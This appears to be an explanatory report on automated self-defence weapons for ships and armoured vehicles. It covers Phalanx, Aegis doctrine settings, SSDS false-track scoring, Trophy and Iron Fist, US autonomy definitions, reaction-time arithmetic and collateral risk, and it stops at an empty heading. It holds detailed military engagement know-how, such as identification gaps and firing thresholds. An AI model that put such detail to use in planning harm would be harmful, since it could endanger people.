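# Autonomous self-defence of crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles: how it works, what networking changes and how it is reviewed

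## What counts as autonomous defence of a crewed platform, and why is firing automated?

Autonomous self-defence is the ability of a ship, aircraft or vehicle to detect an incoming weapon, select it as a target and act against it without a further human decision. The crew switch the defence on, set limits on what it may engage and can usually turn it off. Navies and armies have had such systems for decades and rely on them mainly against attacks that leave very little time to react, such as missiles flying low over the sea and rockets fired at armoured vehicles.

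Ziezulewicz (2024) reported in *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* that the American destroyer, in the Red Sea, used its Phalanx to shoot down a missile from Yemen's Houthi movement. The Phalanx is a close-in weapon system, a short-range mount that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles and aircraft. Its cannon can fire 4,500 rounds a minute, and in automatic mode it needs no order to fire. The radar finds an approaching object, the computer compares its path and speed with preset limits, and the gun fires if both are within those limits. A sailor watches and can stop it.

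Air defences can also run in a mode that requires an operator's approval before the weapon fires. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes both this mode and the automatic one in its 2017 survey of existing weapons, *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems*. SIPRI assumed that close-in systems normally run in the automatic mode because they are the last line of defence, but it found too little public information to compare the rules that different forces follow.

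### Who selects the target

The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines the terms for US forces in its glossary. An autonomous weapon system, once someone has switched it on, can "select and engage targets without further intervention" from its operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system also selects and engages targets by itself, but its design lets an operator end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, including when the weapon malfunctions. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected.

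Whether a weapon is autonomous therefore depends on whether the operator or the weapon selects the targets, not on how closely it is supervised or how much of its work is automated. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, alert the operator to them, prioritise the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself to impact, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage. A ship's gun is working semi-autonomously if a sailor designates a particular incoming missile and the gun does the rest. If the sailor has only enabled the gun and its computer selects the missile, the engagement is autonomous, even if the sailor is watching closely.

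The sailor does not select the target by enabling a gun that fires only at fast objects heading for the ship. Under the glossary's definition, a "specific target group" has to be a discrete set, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft or a particular flotilla, and "anything that approaches the ship above a certain speed" is a general class of target. The crew also usually enables the defence before the missile is in view, so at that moment there is no particular missile to select.

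The boundary is harder to draw for offensive weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that scatters before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the original selection of the formation allows the swarm to hunt for the individual tanks. The article also argues that whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on the choice to let it act alone as well as on its technical capacity. Its example is the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The Altius can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but operators have used it with a person making the final decision.

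For approval purposes, the Department of Defense treats a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as an autonomous weapon system. A ship's gun with an automatic mode stays in that category even while its crew keeps it in the mode that requires their approval to fire.

American officers have misread the policy too. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary from a Washington think tank, recounts how a colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements said that existing policy required a human to authorise each engagement. Neither the 2012 directive then in force nor its 2023 successor contains such a rule. Both set a looser requirement that designs allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Some autonomous weapons also need approval from top Pentagon officials, known as senior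 review. The 2023 directive exempts operator-supervised defence of crewed platforms from this review if the targets are materiel and the attack is time-critical or a saturation attack.

The definitions do not mention machine learning either. As CSIS pointed out, conventional software is enough to make some weapons autonomous, and a decades-old air defence computer with fixed rules can meet the definitions as fully as a new system with a trained neural network.

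This wording may change, because a White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, according to Just Security. In August 2026, *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives from the Department of War (as the Department of Defense is now called), still showed the January 2023 version.

### What these defences engage, and how many countries have them

Materiel means equipment, such as missiles, drones, boats and aircraft, as opposed to people. The term describes what the weapon aims at, but people can still be hurt, for example when the target is a crewed aircraft. SIPRI noted that the shipboard Phalanx can engage fast attack craft as well as missiles, while its land-based relative, the Centurion, can engage only incoming projectiles. It attributed the difference mainly to the greater risk on land of collateral damage and of hitting the wrong target.

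A defence can destroy or damage the threat, usually with bullets or an interceptor missile (hard kill), or jam or decoy it so that its guidance loses track of the ship or vehicle it was following (soft kill). Most of the air defences in SIPRI's survey relied on hard kill, and some could do both. Vehicles carry a comparable defence called an active protection system, which detects an incoming rocket, missile or shell and intercepts or misdirects it.

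SIPRI traced the first automatic air defence system, the Mark 56, to Bell Laboratories and the MIT Radiation Laboratory during the Second World War, and judged that the operating principle had not fundamentally changed since. By 2017 at least 89 countries had automatic air defences, and 63 of them had more than one type. Active protection systems were much rarer. SIPRI counted 17 hard-kill models, of which seven were in use, three were in development, six had never reached service and one had been retired. Nine countries produced them. SIPRI listed ten countries as users, including the United States, even though it reported that the United States had not yet formally acquired or fielded such a system.

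Foreign Affairs' *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* gives a much lower figure, with 30 or more countries operating air and missile defences or vehicle anti-rocket systems that have autonomous modes. SIPRI's map of air defences covers "automatic" and "semi-automatic" systems together, whereas the lower figure includes only systems with a mode in which the weapon can act without approval. The lower figure also dates from 2015 or earlier. Both figures include land-based batteries that protect cities or bases, so neither shows how many countries have such defences on crewed ships and vehicles. It is safest to conclude that dozens of countries have some form of automated air defence, and that in 2017 only a handful had automated protection for vehicles.

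### From search to cease-fire

Almost all of these defences follow the same sequence: search, detect, track, identify, rank, engage, assess and cease fire. The sensor, typically a radar, sweeps an area and picks up a reflection. The computer links successive reflections into a track, its running estimate of one object's position, motion and identity. Every later step depends on the track, so an error in it carries through to the decision to fire.

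The Phalanx identifies a threat by its motion, without establishing what the object is or who sent it. SIPRI described three checks: whether the object is getting closer, whether its predicted path will hit the ship, and how fast it is moving. The gun engages only objects within a set range of speeds, which the crew can adjust.

Other safeguards have to fill that gap. Operators can load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and mark zones where it is safe to fire. Larger missile defences often carry identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. A correct answer shows that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one proves very little, because an airliner, an enemy bomber and a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder may all fail to reply correctly. SIPRI found IFF to be uncommon on close-in weapon systems.

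When several threats arrive together, the computer ranks them. Close-in systems generally engage the most imminent one first. A system that protects a wide area, such as Israel's Iron Dome, estimates where each rocket will land and whether it is worth intercepting. The defence then fires, checks whether the threat is still coming, and either fires again, moves to the next target or stops.

The crew's part in this varies with the mode and the platform:

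| Step | Ship, approval mode | Ship, supervised automatic mode | Vehicle active protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Decides when to switch on | Decides when to switch on and sets the limits | Decides when to switch on |
| Detect, track | Watches | Watches | No part |
| Identify, rank | Checks the result and can overrule it | Watches and can veto | No part |
| Engage | Must approve | Can veto | No part |
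| Assess | Decides whether to fire again | Watches | Sees the result afterwards |
| Cease fire | Can order it | Can order it | Can switch off before the next attack |

In supervised automatic mode, people make most of the decisions before the attack. The commander decides whether the situation justifies enabling the weapon, and the crew chooses the speed limits, zones and other conditions. A veto during the attack is a check on those choices, and its value depends on how many seconds the crew has.

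### The time budget

For a ship facing a low-flying missile, the curve of the Earth sets the limit. A radar cannot normally see a missile that is still below the horizon, however powerful the radar is. The distance from an antenna at height *h* to the horizon is roughly the square root of 2*Rh*, where *R* is the Earth's radius. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards, which engineers allow for by using a radius about a third larger than the real one, some 8,500 km. With heights in metres and distance in kilometres, the formula becomes 4.12 × √*h*. The missile has a horizon of its own, so the greatest distance at which the radar can see it is:

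*d* ≈ 4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height)

For an antenna 20 metres above the water and a missile flying at 5 metres, the square roots are 4.47 and 2.24, which gives a distance of about 28 km. The table shows how long a missile takes to cover that distance at two speeds, one a little below the speed of sound and one well above it. It also gives times for the last nautical mile, which is the distance at issue in the *Gravely* case, and for a rocket fired at a vehicle from 60 metres away.

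| Situation | Distance | Speed | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower missile, from the radar horizon | 28 km | 300 m/s | 92 seconds |
| Faster missile, from the radar horizon | 28 km | 900 m/s | 31 seconds |
| Slower missile, last nautical mile | 1.85 km | 300 m/s | 6 seconds |
| Faster missile, last nautical mile | 1.85 km | 900 m/s | 2 seconds |
| Rocket fired at a vehicle | 60 m | 300 m/s | 0.2 seconds |

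The figures for the radar horizon are upper limits, because reflections from the waves can hide the missile from the radar even after it has crossed the horizon. A taller mast helps only modestly, since the distance to the horizon grows with the square root of height. Doubling the antenna's height to 40 metres moves the horizon out to about 35 km, which gives the ship roughly eight more seconds against the faster missile.

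The crew cannot use all of this time to decide, because the defence needs some of it to launch an interceptor and reach the missile. SIPRI gives six seconds from detection to launch for the Rapier, a British land-based missile system. If a ship's defence took as long, 25 of the 31 seconds would remain against the faster missile, including the interceptor's flight time. Every ten seconds that an officer spends checking a track brings that missile 9 km closer, about a third of the distance at which the radar could first detect it.

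The problem is worse in a saturation attack, which involves so many weapons at once that a defence may be unable to deal with them all. If four of the faster missiles appeared together and an officer took five seconds to approve each shot, the approvals alone would take 20 of the 31 seconds. Equipment also limits how many targets a defence can engage at once. SIPRI cites reports that Russia's land-based S-400 can track more than 300 targets at once but engage only about 36.

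Crews in recent combat have faced a mix of threats. Bahtic (2026) reported in *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* that USS Spruance destroyed twelve drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles over a single deployment. A crew may have minutes to decide how to respond to a slow drone but only seconds for a fast missile, so the case for automatic fire is much stronger against fast missiles.

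A ship's crew may therefore have time to veto an engagement, particularly if they have tracked the missile since it came over the horizon. By the last nautical mile, a sailor might have time to press a stop button but would have almost none to check whether the target was the right one.

A vehicle's crew does not have time even to press a button. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to an expected signal, and by then the rocket has arrived. For this reason, all 17 active protection systems in SIPRI's survey could carry out the whole sequence from detection to interception on their own. SIPRI also cites an estimate that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds could stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the missile was launched at least 400 metres away. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers only 90 metres in 300 milliseconds, so the estimate must be based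 on a faster missile or include other delays, such as the interceptor's flight time.

The crew can still override the system or shut it down, which may prevent a second mistaken shot but comes too late to stop the first. The Department of Defense's definition of an operator-supervised weapon requires that operators be able to end engagements before unacceptable damage occurs. A vehicle defence easily meets that requirement if the crew need only be able to halt a run of faulty shots, but hardly meets it if they must be able to stop each one.

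## How do ships defend themselves automatically?

Most warships defend themselves in layers. Long-range missiles engage attackers far from the ship, shorter-range missiles and decoys deal with whatever gets past them, and a close-in weapon is the last resort. Both individual weapons and the ship's overall combat system can be automated. A close-in mount such as the Phalanx has its own radars and computer and can carry out a whole engagement without the rest of the ship. A ship-wide combat system connects the ship's other sensors and weapons, and its software can also fire those weapons.

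### One engagement by a Phalanx

The Phalanx is the most numerous close-in weapon in the world, according to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval guns, which put the total at about 900 systems in 22 navies by 2007. Its search radar, tracking radar and gun share a single mount, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)*. Sailors control it from a panel near the gun or from another in the combat information centre, where officers direct the fighting.

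An engagement begins when the search radar detects an object and the computer starts a track. According to NavWeaps, the computer on the version introduced in 1988 ranks approaching threats at about 9,100 metres and engages them at about 3,600 metres. A missile takes about 18 seconds to travel between those two distances at 300 metres a second, and about six seconds at 900 metres a second.

The tracking radar then follows the target and aims the gun. Once the gun fires, the radar follows both the bullets and the missile, and the computer uses the gap between them to correct the aim. NavWeaps lists a maximum effective range of about 1,490 metres, so against the slower missile most hits would come in the last five seconds before impact. The computer then assesses whether the target is destroyed, and the gun stops or keeps firing.

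*Close-In Weapon System Radar*, part of a US Navy training manual, describes the Phalanx's two main modes. In both, the computer determines which object is a threat. In automatic mode the gun then fires without an order. In manual mode the computer shows a "recommend fire" signal and the operator fires the gun. The operator's approval is an independent check only if the operator has information the mount lacks, such as what the ship's other sensors show or which friendly aircraft are nearby.

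An override lets the operator break off an engagement, but it is of little use once the gun has opened fire. The gun can fire continuously or in bursts of 60 or 100 rounds, and at 4,500 rounds a minute a burst of 100 lasts 1.3 seconds. A sailor who saw the gun fire at the wrong object would probably still be recognising the mistake when the burst ended. The override is more useful in the seconds before the gun fires, or between bursts.

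### What the radar measures and what it misses

The Phalanx evaluates an object by its approach, speed and predicted path, which shows how close the object will pass to the ship if it keeps flying straight. An object 4 km away on a course 2 degrees off the direct line to the ship will pass about 140 metres from it. At 10 degrees off, it will pass almost 700 metres away.

These measurements do not establish what the object is or what it is meant to hit. *USS Mason takes down drone for at least the second time this month* (Correll, 2023) reported that in December 2023 the American destroyer shot down an attack drone heading towards it, but that officials were not sure the ship was the drone's target. The crew had good reason to fire anyway, since they could have lost the ship by waiting to find out. However, a friendly jet returning at low level could produce similar measurements to a missile,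 and with radar alone the computer would have little basis for telling them apart.

The current version, Block 1B, also has a thermal camera. According to the US Navy's *MK 15* (2021), a public fact sheet, it can engage small fast boats, helicopters and drones as well as missiles and aircraft. The camera image may help a sailor recognise a fishing boat or a helicopter, which cannot be identified from speed and course. The fact sheet describes automatic engagement of missiles and high-speed aircraft, but does not specify whether the gun may also fire at boats and drones without approval.

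### Close-in weapons with different control logic

Like the Phalanx, the Dutch-designed Goalkeeper carries its own search and tracking radars and can run the sequence from search to kill assessment automatically, although according to the fact sheet the Phalanx is the only deployed close-in weapon that can perform every step by itself. The Goalkeeper fires a larger shell, but its control logic is much the same.

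The Rolling Airframe Missile is a short-range American and German weapon. *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development* (Whitely, 2001) describes it as a "fire-and-forget" weapon that depends on the ship to point it accurately at a target and then on its own guidance. The ship's sensors and software choose the target, and a crew that wants to veto the shot should do so before launch, whereas a Phalanx crew can still stop the gun between bursts.

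SeaRAM carries these missiles on a mount derived from the Phalanx and uses the Phalanx's sensors. Like the Phalanx gun, it can find its own targets, but it fires guided missiles, which have a longer range. The decision to launch is also more important than the decision to fire the gun, because the missile keeps searching for a target after it leaves the ship.

### Ship-wide combat systems

Navies automated the rest of the ship more gradually. CNAS (2021), an American think tank, traced the US military's move towards automated air defence to the Japanese kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945. But the US Navy's first combat computers, in the early 1960s, mainly helped sailors plot tracks by hand. Norcutt (2001) writes in *Ship Self-Defense System Architecture* that the accuracy of those tracks depended heavily on the operators' interest, dexterity and energy.

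Aegis, which the US Navy first fielded in 1983, connects a ship's main radar with its weapons against aircraft, surface ships and submarines. More than eighty American warships carried it when the defence analyst Paul Scharre was researching *Army of None* (2018). A computer called Command and Decision controls the radar and weapons by following engagement rules in software, which the Navy calls doctrine. The crew sets these rules in advance to specify which tracks the system may engage and whether it needs human approval first.

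The Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS) does a similar job on American ships without Aegis. It is the core of the combat system on aircraft carriers and amphibious ships, according to *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS) Mk 2 Integrated Combat Systems*, an assessment by the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E. It combines detections from several radars with IFF replies and the radio emissions of approaching missiles, so it has more evidence of a contact's identity than a Phalanx operating alone. It can also coordinate guns and missiles with jamming and decoys.

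SSDS can operate with different degrees of automation. As an adviser, it shows operators a "recommend engage" message and leaves the firing to them. In automatic mode, it fires weapons, jams or launches decoys by itself. Norcutt describes a live test aboard USS Whidbey Island in June 1993, in which a prototype linked seven sensors and three weapon systems. It used the Rolling Airframe Missile and the Phalanx to engage a towed decoy and a remotely piloted jet almost simultaneously. The whole sequence from detection to firing was automatic. The test proved that the parts worked together, but because it was planned and had only two targets, it could not show how the system would perform in crowded airspace.

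FAS describes an upgrade that lets a ship's command system control the sensors, mode and doctrine of its Phalanx, which otherwise works independently. With this upgrade, the rules that govern the gun may be in the ship's software as well as in the mount.

### From manual to fully automatic

Aegis has four control settings for engagements. The table gives Scharre's description of each, and the last column shows how it fits the US definitions.

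| Setting | What the computer does | What a person does | Kind of engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Displays the track | Directs the engagement and orders the shot | Semi-autonomous |
| Semi-Auto | Works out part of the firing solution | Decides whether to fire | Semi-autonomous |
| Auto SM | Automates more of the preparation | Must still act before the weapon fires | Semi-autonomous |
| Auto-Special | Fires at any track that meets the set conditions | Can intervene to stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous |

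The names are misleading, since a person must still act before each shot in Auto SM. Only Auto-Special removes that requirement. A ship can use several settings at once, because each doctrine statement can apply a different setting to a different kind of threat. A captain might require approval for every shot at an aircraft while allowing automatic fire at cruise missiles, which give less warning.

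Scharre watched a crew demonstrate all four settings in a simulator. In manual, the sailors took well under a minute to launch a missile after a new track appeared. Semi-Auto took less than half as long, and Auto-Special took only a few seconds. Manual control could therefore be fast enough against a single slower missile coming over the horizon, but a crew that needed most of a minute would be too late against a faster one.

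The number of tasks a crew faces at once matters as much as speed. Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the training centre, told Scharre that manual control works well against one or two threats. But a watch has only ten or twelve people, who may be directing fighter aircraft, launching a helicopter and fighting off small boats while missiles come in from several directions. Galluch wanted a person to approve shots as far as possible, but accepted that a crew can become overwhelmed.

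### How a crew writes the rules

Months before a ship sails, a doctrine review board of officers and senior enlisted sailors begins considering the mission, the region and the latest intelligence. It then recommends a set of statements to the captain for approval. The crew needs to know the system's weaknesses to do this well, so a US military specification for combat-system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, requires a volume that helps crews develop doctrine and stresses what the system can and cannot do.

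The board prepares different packages for different situations. Non-saturation doctrine is for when the crew can examine each threat, and saturation doctrine is for attacks that could overwhelm them. Galluch described grouping the saturation statements, after the crew had tested how they overlapped, so that one button activates them all.

The following rules are invented and much simpler than real doctrine, but they show how it works:

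| Rule | Conditions | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The track gives a valid friendly IFF reply or is inside a civilian air lane | Do not engage, whatever the other rules allow |
| 2 | Faster than 250 m/s, lower than 100 m and due to pass within 1 km of the ship | Engage automatically |
| 3 | Any other track due to pass within 5 km of the ship | Alert the operator and wait for a decision |

Two tracks then appear, both 20 km away:

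| | Track A | Track B |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 290 m/s | 60 m/s |
| Height | 8 m | 600 m |
| Predicted closest approach | 100 m | 400 m |
| IFF reply | None | None |
| Time until it reaches the ship | 69 seconds | 5 minutes 33 seconds |
| Result | Rule 2: the system fires | Rule 3: the operator decides |

Track A behaves like an anti-ship missile and leaves little time to react, so the captain has decided in advance to let the system fire. Track B could be an attack drone, but it could also be a light aircraft with a broken transponder. The operator has more than five minutes to radio it, check flight plans or ask another aircraft to look.

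These rules would also allow the system to fire at a friendly jet with a failed transponder if it flew fast and low towards the ship. The captain could reduce that risk by requiring 20 seconds of steady tracking before automatic fire, but Track A would come almost 6 km closer in that time. An unidentified jet at 600 metres could also dive and accelerate, moving from Rule 3 to Rule 2 while the operator was still deciding, and the system would fire. Crews test how their statements overlap, partly to find cases like this.

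Rules also assign labels such as "friendly" and "hostile". Whitely illustrates this with an imagined night attack on a group of amphibious ships. An aircraft is labelled "unknown, assumed friendly" until it leaves the normal pattern of airline traffic, when the label changes to "unknown, assumed hostile". It becomes "positive hostile" when missiles separate from it. The last change is based on an observed attack, but the earlier one is based only on the aircraft's unusual position, so a lost airliner could trigger it.

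### Guarding against targets that do not exist

Radar also picks up reflections from waves, land and birds, and a computer may link several of them into a track of an object that is not there. Automatic fire makes such false tracks more dangerous because no one has to look at them before the weapon fires. *SSDS Mk 2 Combat System Integration* (Thomas, Bailey and colleagues, 2001) reports that, to reduce this danger, the designers of SSDS required the average time between false engagements to be much longer than the expected life of the combat system.

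The system gives each new track a quality score based on how often the radar would produce a false track under current conditions:

*Q* = log₁₀(1 / *F*)

Here *F* is the expected number of false tracks per hour. A score of 3 means one false track in 1,000 hours (about six weeks), and a score of 6 means one in a million hours (about 114 years). The engagement doctrine sets a minimum score, and the system may not fire automatically at a track that scores below it.

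The score changes as the radar keeps looking. Each time a new reflection seems to belong to the track, the system calculates the probability that a stray reflection landed in the right place by chance:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *A*/*G*)^*N*

*A* is the size of the window in which the computer expects the next reflection, *G* is the size of the whole region around the ship, and *N* is the number of radar contacts in that region during one sweep. If the window covers a thousandth of the region, the probability of a chance match is about 5 per cent with 50 contacts and about 39 per cent with 500, so a match is good evidence that the object is real in the first case but much weaker evidence in the second. The score therefore rises quickly in clear conditions and slowly in cluttered ones, and it falls when an expected reflection does not appear.

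SSDS requires a higher score to fire automatically in normal operation than to make a recommendation to the operator. A person may therefore have to decide on weaker evidence than the software would need to fire by itself. When conditions allow, the crew can select a quick-reaction setting that permits automatic fire at the lower score. This gains time but reduces protection against false tracks.

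A high score shows only that something is there. An airliner produces an excellent track, so the system must check identity separately. Just before firing, SSDS sends further IFF queries to give a friendly aircraft a last chance to answer. Radio conditions can temporarily block a reply, so the designers aimed for at least three queries, spaced so that a single fade would not block them all. There may not be time for three if the target is a fast missile.

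### Who switches it on, and how the crew stops it

Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine on an Aegis ship. The captain can delegate that authority, in written orders, to the tactical action officer, who runs the fight from the combat information centre. Galluch said that ships do not sail with weapons doctrine active unless they expect a fight, and described deployments of several months with none active. The doctrine statements were still ready, and the crew could activate them in seconds.

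As another safeguard, a physical switch prevents all of the ship's weapons from firing until a sailor inserts a key and turns it, which changes a light from red to green. With the key at red or removed, the weapons receive no firing voltage, even if the software sends a firing order. Crews use this switch to test their doctrine safely when they arrive in a new region. They activate the doctrine statements with the weapons disabled and watch for any local traffic that would have caused the ship to fire. The test can reveal a badly placed air lane, but it takes place in peacetime conditions, and traffic and radio signals may be very different in a battle.

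The crew in Scharre's demonstration left the key at red even in Auto-Special. They turned it to green only when Galluch ordered it, after the simulated threat had appeared, and the tactical action officer turned it back as soon as the missile had launched. In practice, the crew used the key to approve each shot. This worked because the simulator presented one threat at a time. In a saturation attack, the key would probably have to stay at green, since turning it for every missile would bring back the delay that Auto-Special is meant to remove.

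Aegis also let the crew abort a missile after launch. In the last part of the demonstration, Galluch ordered them to do this, and the missile disappeared from the radar a few seconds after a sailor pressed a button. A crew has time to abort a missile if its target is far enough away, but they can't recall bullets fired by a Phalanx.

### Recent combat

Official statements about recent fighting contain little information about how much of this automation crews used. The best-known case is USS Gravely's use of its Phalanx in January 2024. In a statement quoted in RedState's *US Navy Ship Has Close Call With Houthi Missile* (2024), US Central Command gave the time and reported that the ship had shot down one anti-ship cruise missile without injuries or damage, but did not name the weapon or the mode it was in.

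CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea* cites four unnamed officials as saying that the missile came within a mile of the ship, and that American destroyers had stopped earlier ones at eight miles or more. The Phalanx's bullets are effective only at about a mile, so the short distance does not mean that the gun reacted late. It was unusual, though, for a missile to get so close. An unnamed official declined to tell Ziezulewicz why the ship had used the gun when it had longer-range weapons, and rejected the idea that Houthi attacks had become more sophisticated.

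The gun was probably in automatic mode. SIPRI assumed that this is normal for close-in weapons, and The National (2024) estimated that the missile could have been as little as five seconds from the ship. But an operator already watching the track could have pressed a fire button in time, so the missile's closeness alone does not prove that the gun was in automatic mode.

The sources consulted also do not say which control mode crews used in the larger battles of 2026, or whether any American ship has used Auto-Special in combat. Bahtic placed USS Spruance's shootdowns in a deployment that included Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. *After 40 days of combat, Navy destroyer returns home* (Hlad, 2026) reported that USS Frank E. Petersen Jr. had fended off scores of Iranian missiles and drones during a ten-month deployment. The number of targets destroyed does not show which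 mode either crew used, because a crew could have approved each shot at scores of drones spread over 40 days, while a handful of missiles arriving together might have required automatic fire.

Some evidence suggests that the Navy adjusted its systems during the fighting. Fabey's *US destroyer commanding officer touts reach-back support for Aegis operations in Red Sea* reports that the commander of USS Carney credited technicians ashore with helping the crew use and adapt Aegis against missiles and drones. That help could have involved anything from radar settings to engagement rules.

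The sources consulted do not establish whether any navy has added machine learning to the firing decisions of these systems. The systems described here rely on calculations programmed by engineers and conditions set by crews. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the American policy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. Aegis is a partial exception, because a crew can rewrite its doctrine before each deployment and switch it off at any time. But the crew cannot redesign the software that builds the tracks, and even carefully written rules will produce the wrong response if the track is wrong.

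## How do vehicles and aircraft defend themselves automatically?

Armoured vehicles mostly face rockets and missiles fired from close by, and their active protection systems usually shoot these down. Aircraft mostly face guided missiles, which they usually decoy or jam. Crews of both often let the equipment act by itself. Errors are more dangerous in vehicle systems, because these fire weapons close to people on foot.

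### From detection to interception

Israeli tanks have used Trophy, a self-defence system made by the Israeli company Rafael, since 2009, and the US Army has bought it for the Abrams tank. Breaking Defense's *Trophy APS* (2018), which draws on an interview with a Rafael executive, explains how it works. Several radars around the vehicle cover every direction. When they detect an object, the computer first rules out things that are harmless to the tank, such as bullets and birds. If the threat is real, the system warns the crew and nearby vehicles, but it fires only if the object is likely to hit the tank.

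Trophy then fires a small, tight group of metal projectiles at a particular point on the warhead to disable it before it detonates. It also works out from the radar data where the shot came from and sends that location to the crew and other vehicles.

Predicting whether an incoming object will hit the vehicle matters most for safety. *Technical Challenges of the U.S. Army's Ground Combat Vehicle Program* (Kempinski and Murphy, 2012), a Congressional Budget Office working paper, explains that most systems calculate whether the object will enter a protected zone around the vehicle. The zone needs a margin for error. If a rocket is 100 metres away, an error of one degree in its measured direction shifts the predicted point of impact by about 1.7 metres, and a tank is less than 4 metres wide. If the margin is wide, the system will sometimes fire at rockets that would have missed, but if it is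 narrow, the system may ignore a rocket that hits. Tracking the rocket for longer improves the prediction but leaves less time to stop it, because a rocket flying at 300 metres a second comes 3 metres closer every hundredth of a second.

Like the Phalanx, these systems judge an object by its speed and path. Mistaken identity is less of a problem for a tank than for a ship, since friendly aircraft do not normally fly straight at a tank from 100 metres away. False targets are still a concern. Kempinski and Murphy recall that the radar of the Sergeant York, an American anti-aircraft gun vehicle, once classified a latrine's ventilation fan as a possible threat.

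Iron Fist, from the Israeli company Elbit Systems, uses a different kind of interceptor. According to the U.S. Army's *Army announces improved test results in lightweight active protection systems*, it combines optical sensors with radar and launches a projectile that explodes near the threat and away from the vehicle. *Iron Fist (IF)*, a page from Elbit's American partner General Dynamics, attributes the projectile's effect on the threat to a shock wave.

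The explosion therefore has to be timed precisely. EDR Magazine's *Elbit Systems Iron Fist* reports that the system loads data on the threat into the interceptor's fuse, and that Elbit considers timing even more important than direction. The article puts the combined speed of the interceptor and a solid tank round at about 2,000 metres a second, so an error of one millisecond would misplace the explosion by about 2 metres. It also mentions "AI-based algorithms" for analysing the threat, which could mean either a trained neural network or conventional software.

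| | Trophy | Iron Fist |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Radar | Radar and infrared cameras |
| Interceptor | Metal projectiles aimed at the warhead | Explosive projectile that detonates near the threat |
| US vehicle | Abrams tank | Bradley infantry fighting vehicle |
| Weight added in 2022 US tests | About 2,270 kg | About 810 kg |
| Does a person approve each shot? | No | No |

### What the crew can control

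The crew has no time to react to a rocket, so they can only switch the system on or off in advance and, on some versions, choose which directions it covers. *TROPHY*, a product page from Rafael's American partner Leonardo DRS, lists protection zones that users can define and safety zones for friendly troops.

These settings matter most when soldiers are getting in or out of the vehicle. DOT&E's *Active Protection System (APS) for Abrams and Bradley* reports that senior sergeants in a September 2022 trial of Iron Fist asked for a way to put selected protection zones on standby during loading and unloading. If a zone covered a quarter of the horizon, putting it on standby would leave that quarter without an interceptor while soldiers were in the open, but keeping it active would risk an interceptor injuring them. The commander has to choose without knowing whether an attack is coming.

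The sergeants also wanted the system to alert the crew to near misses so that the crew could fire back at the attacker. Such an alert would help the crew after an attack but would not give them control over the interceptor.

Crews need practice to make such choices well. When the US Army tested Trophy with an armoured platoon in late 2018, DOT&E found that the lack of simulator support made it harder for the unit to work out tactics for using the system.

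Published details cited by SIPRI suggest that Rafael's Trophy works differently on uncrewed vehicles, where it shuts down if it loses contact with the remote operator.

### The danger to people nearby

Interceptors have ranged from small shaped charges, which concentrate their blast in one direction, to 105 mm warheads that scatter fragments like artillery shells. Kempinski and Murphy call the risk to nearby soldiers and civilians a great concern, made worse because interceptors must launch without human intervention. They found that the United States and Israel tended to choose interceptors that reduced this danger, but that none removed it.

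Designers can reduce the danger by controlling where the interceptor's energy goes. Trophy fires its projectiles back along the path of the attack, which protects people elsewhere but not anyone on that line. Quick Kill, which the American company Raytheon developed for the US Army, fires downwards at the threat. Iron Fist relies on blast. Elbit Systems' *Iron Fist* (2018) claims "minimal collateral damage" for this approach and lists hardware and software safeguards against false firing.

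The system can also intercept the threat within inches of the vehicle, as the American Iron Curtain does. Its maker, Artis, argues that this greatly reduces the danger to soldiers and civilians nearby. But the design moved some of that danger to the vehicle. When the US Army tested Iron Curtain on the Stryker, a wheeled armoured vehicle, DOT&E reported regular damage to the vehicle's armour even after successful interceptions.

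Few public figures exist for the danger. The Rafael executive told Breaking Defense that the risk of harm to nearby troops or civilians was below 1 per cent, even if the incoming warhead exploded. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many people were nearby and how close they were. If the risk were exactly 1 per cent, the chance that at least one of 50 such explosions would cause harm would be about 40 per cent.

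The executive also said that Trophy had intercepted missiles without injuring tank commanders who had their heads out of the hatch. SIPRI cited a report that Trophy caused no civilian casualties in the 2014 Gaza conflict, but cautioned that little was known about how these systems affect civilians and friendly forces. Under Israeli procedures, infantry are supposed to keep well away from armoured vehicles, but in combat they often shelter behind tanks, including those with Trophy.

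American officials were more cautious than Trophy's manufacturer, Rafael. The Congressional Research Service's *Army and Marine Corps Active Protection System (APS) Efforts* (2016) reports both Rafael's claim that independent tests proved "minimal risk" and the US Army's objection that Trophy complied only with Israeli safety boards. DOT&E's public summaries of the later American tests describe how well the armour protected the crew but give no injury rate for people outside the vehicle.

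The Congressional Research Service warned that crews might have to switch the system off near troops or civilians, for example in cities. That would remove protection where attackers can get close. Army officials countered that the incoming weapon might be much more dangerous to people nearby than the small interceptor. This argument is strong if the rocket would have hit the vehicle and exploded anyway, but much weaker if the system fires at a false target or at a rocket that would have landed harmlessly in open ground.

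### What official tests found

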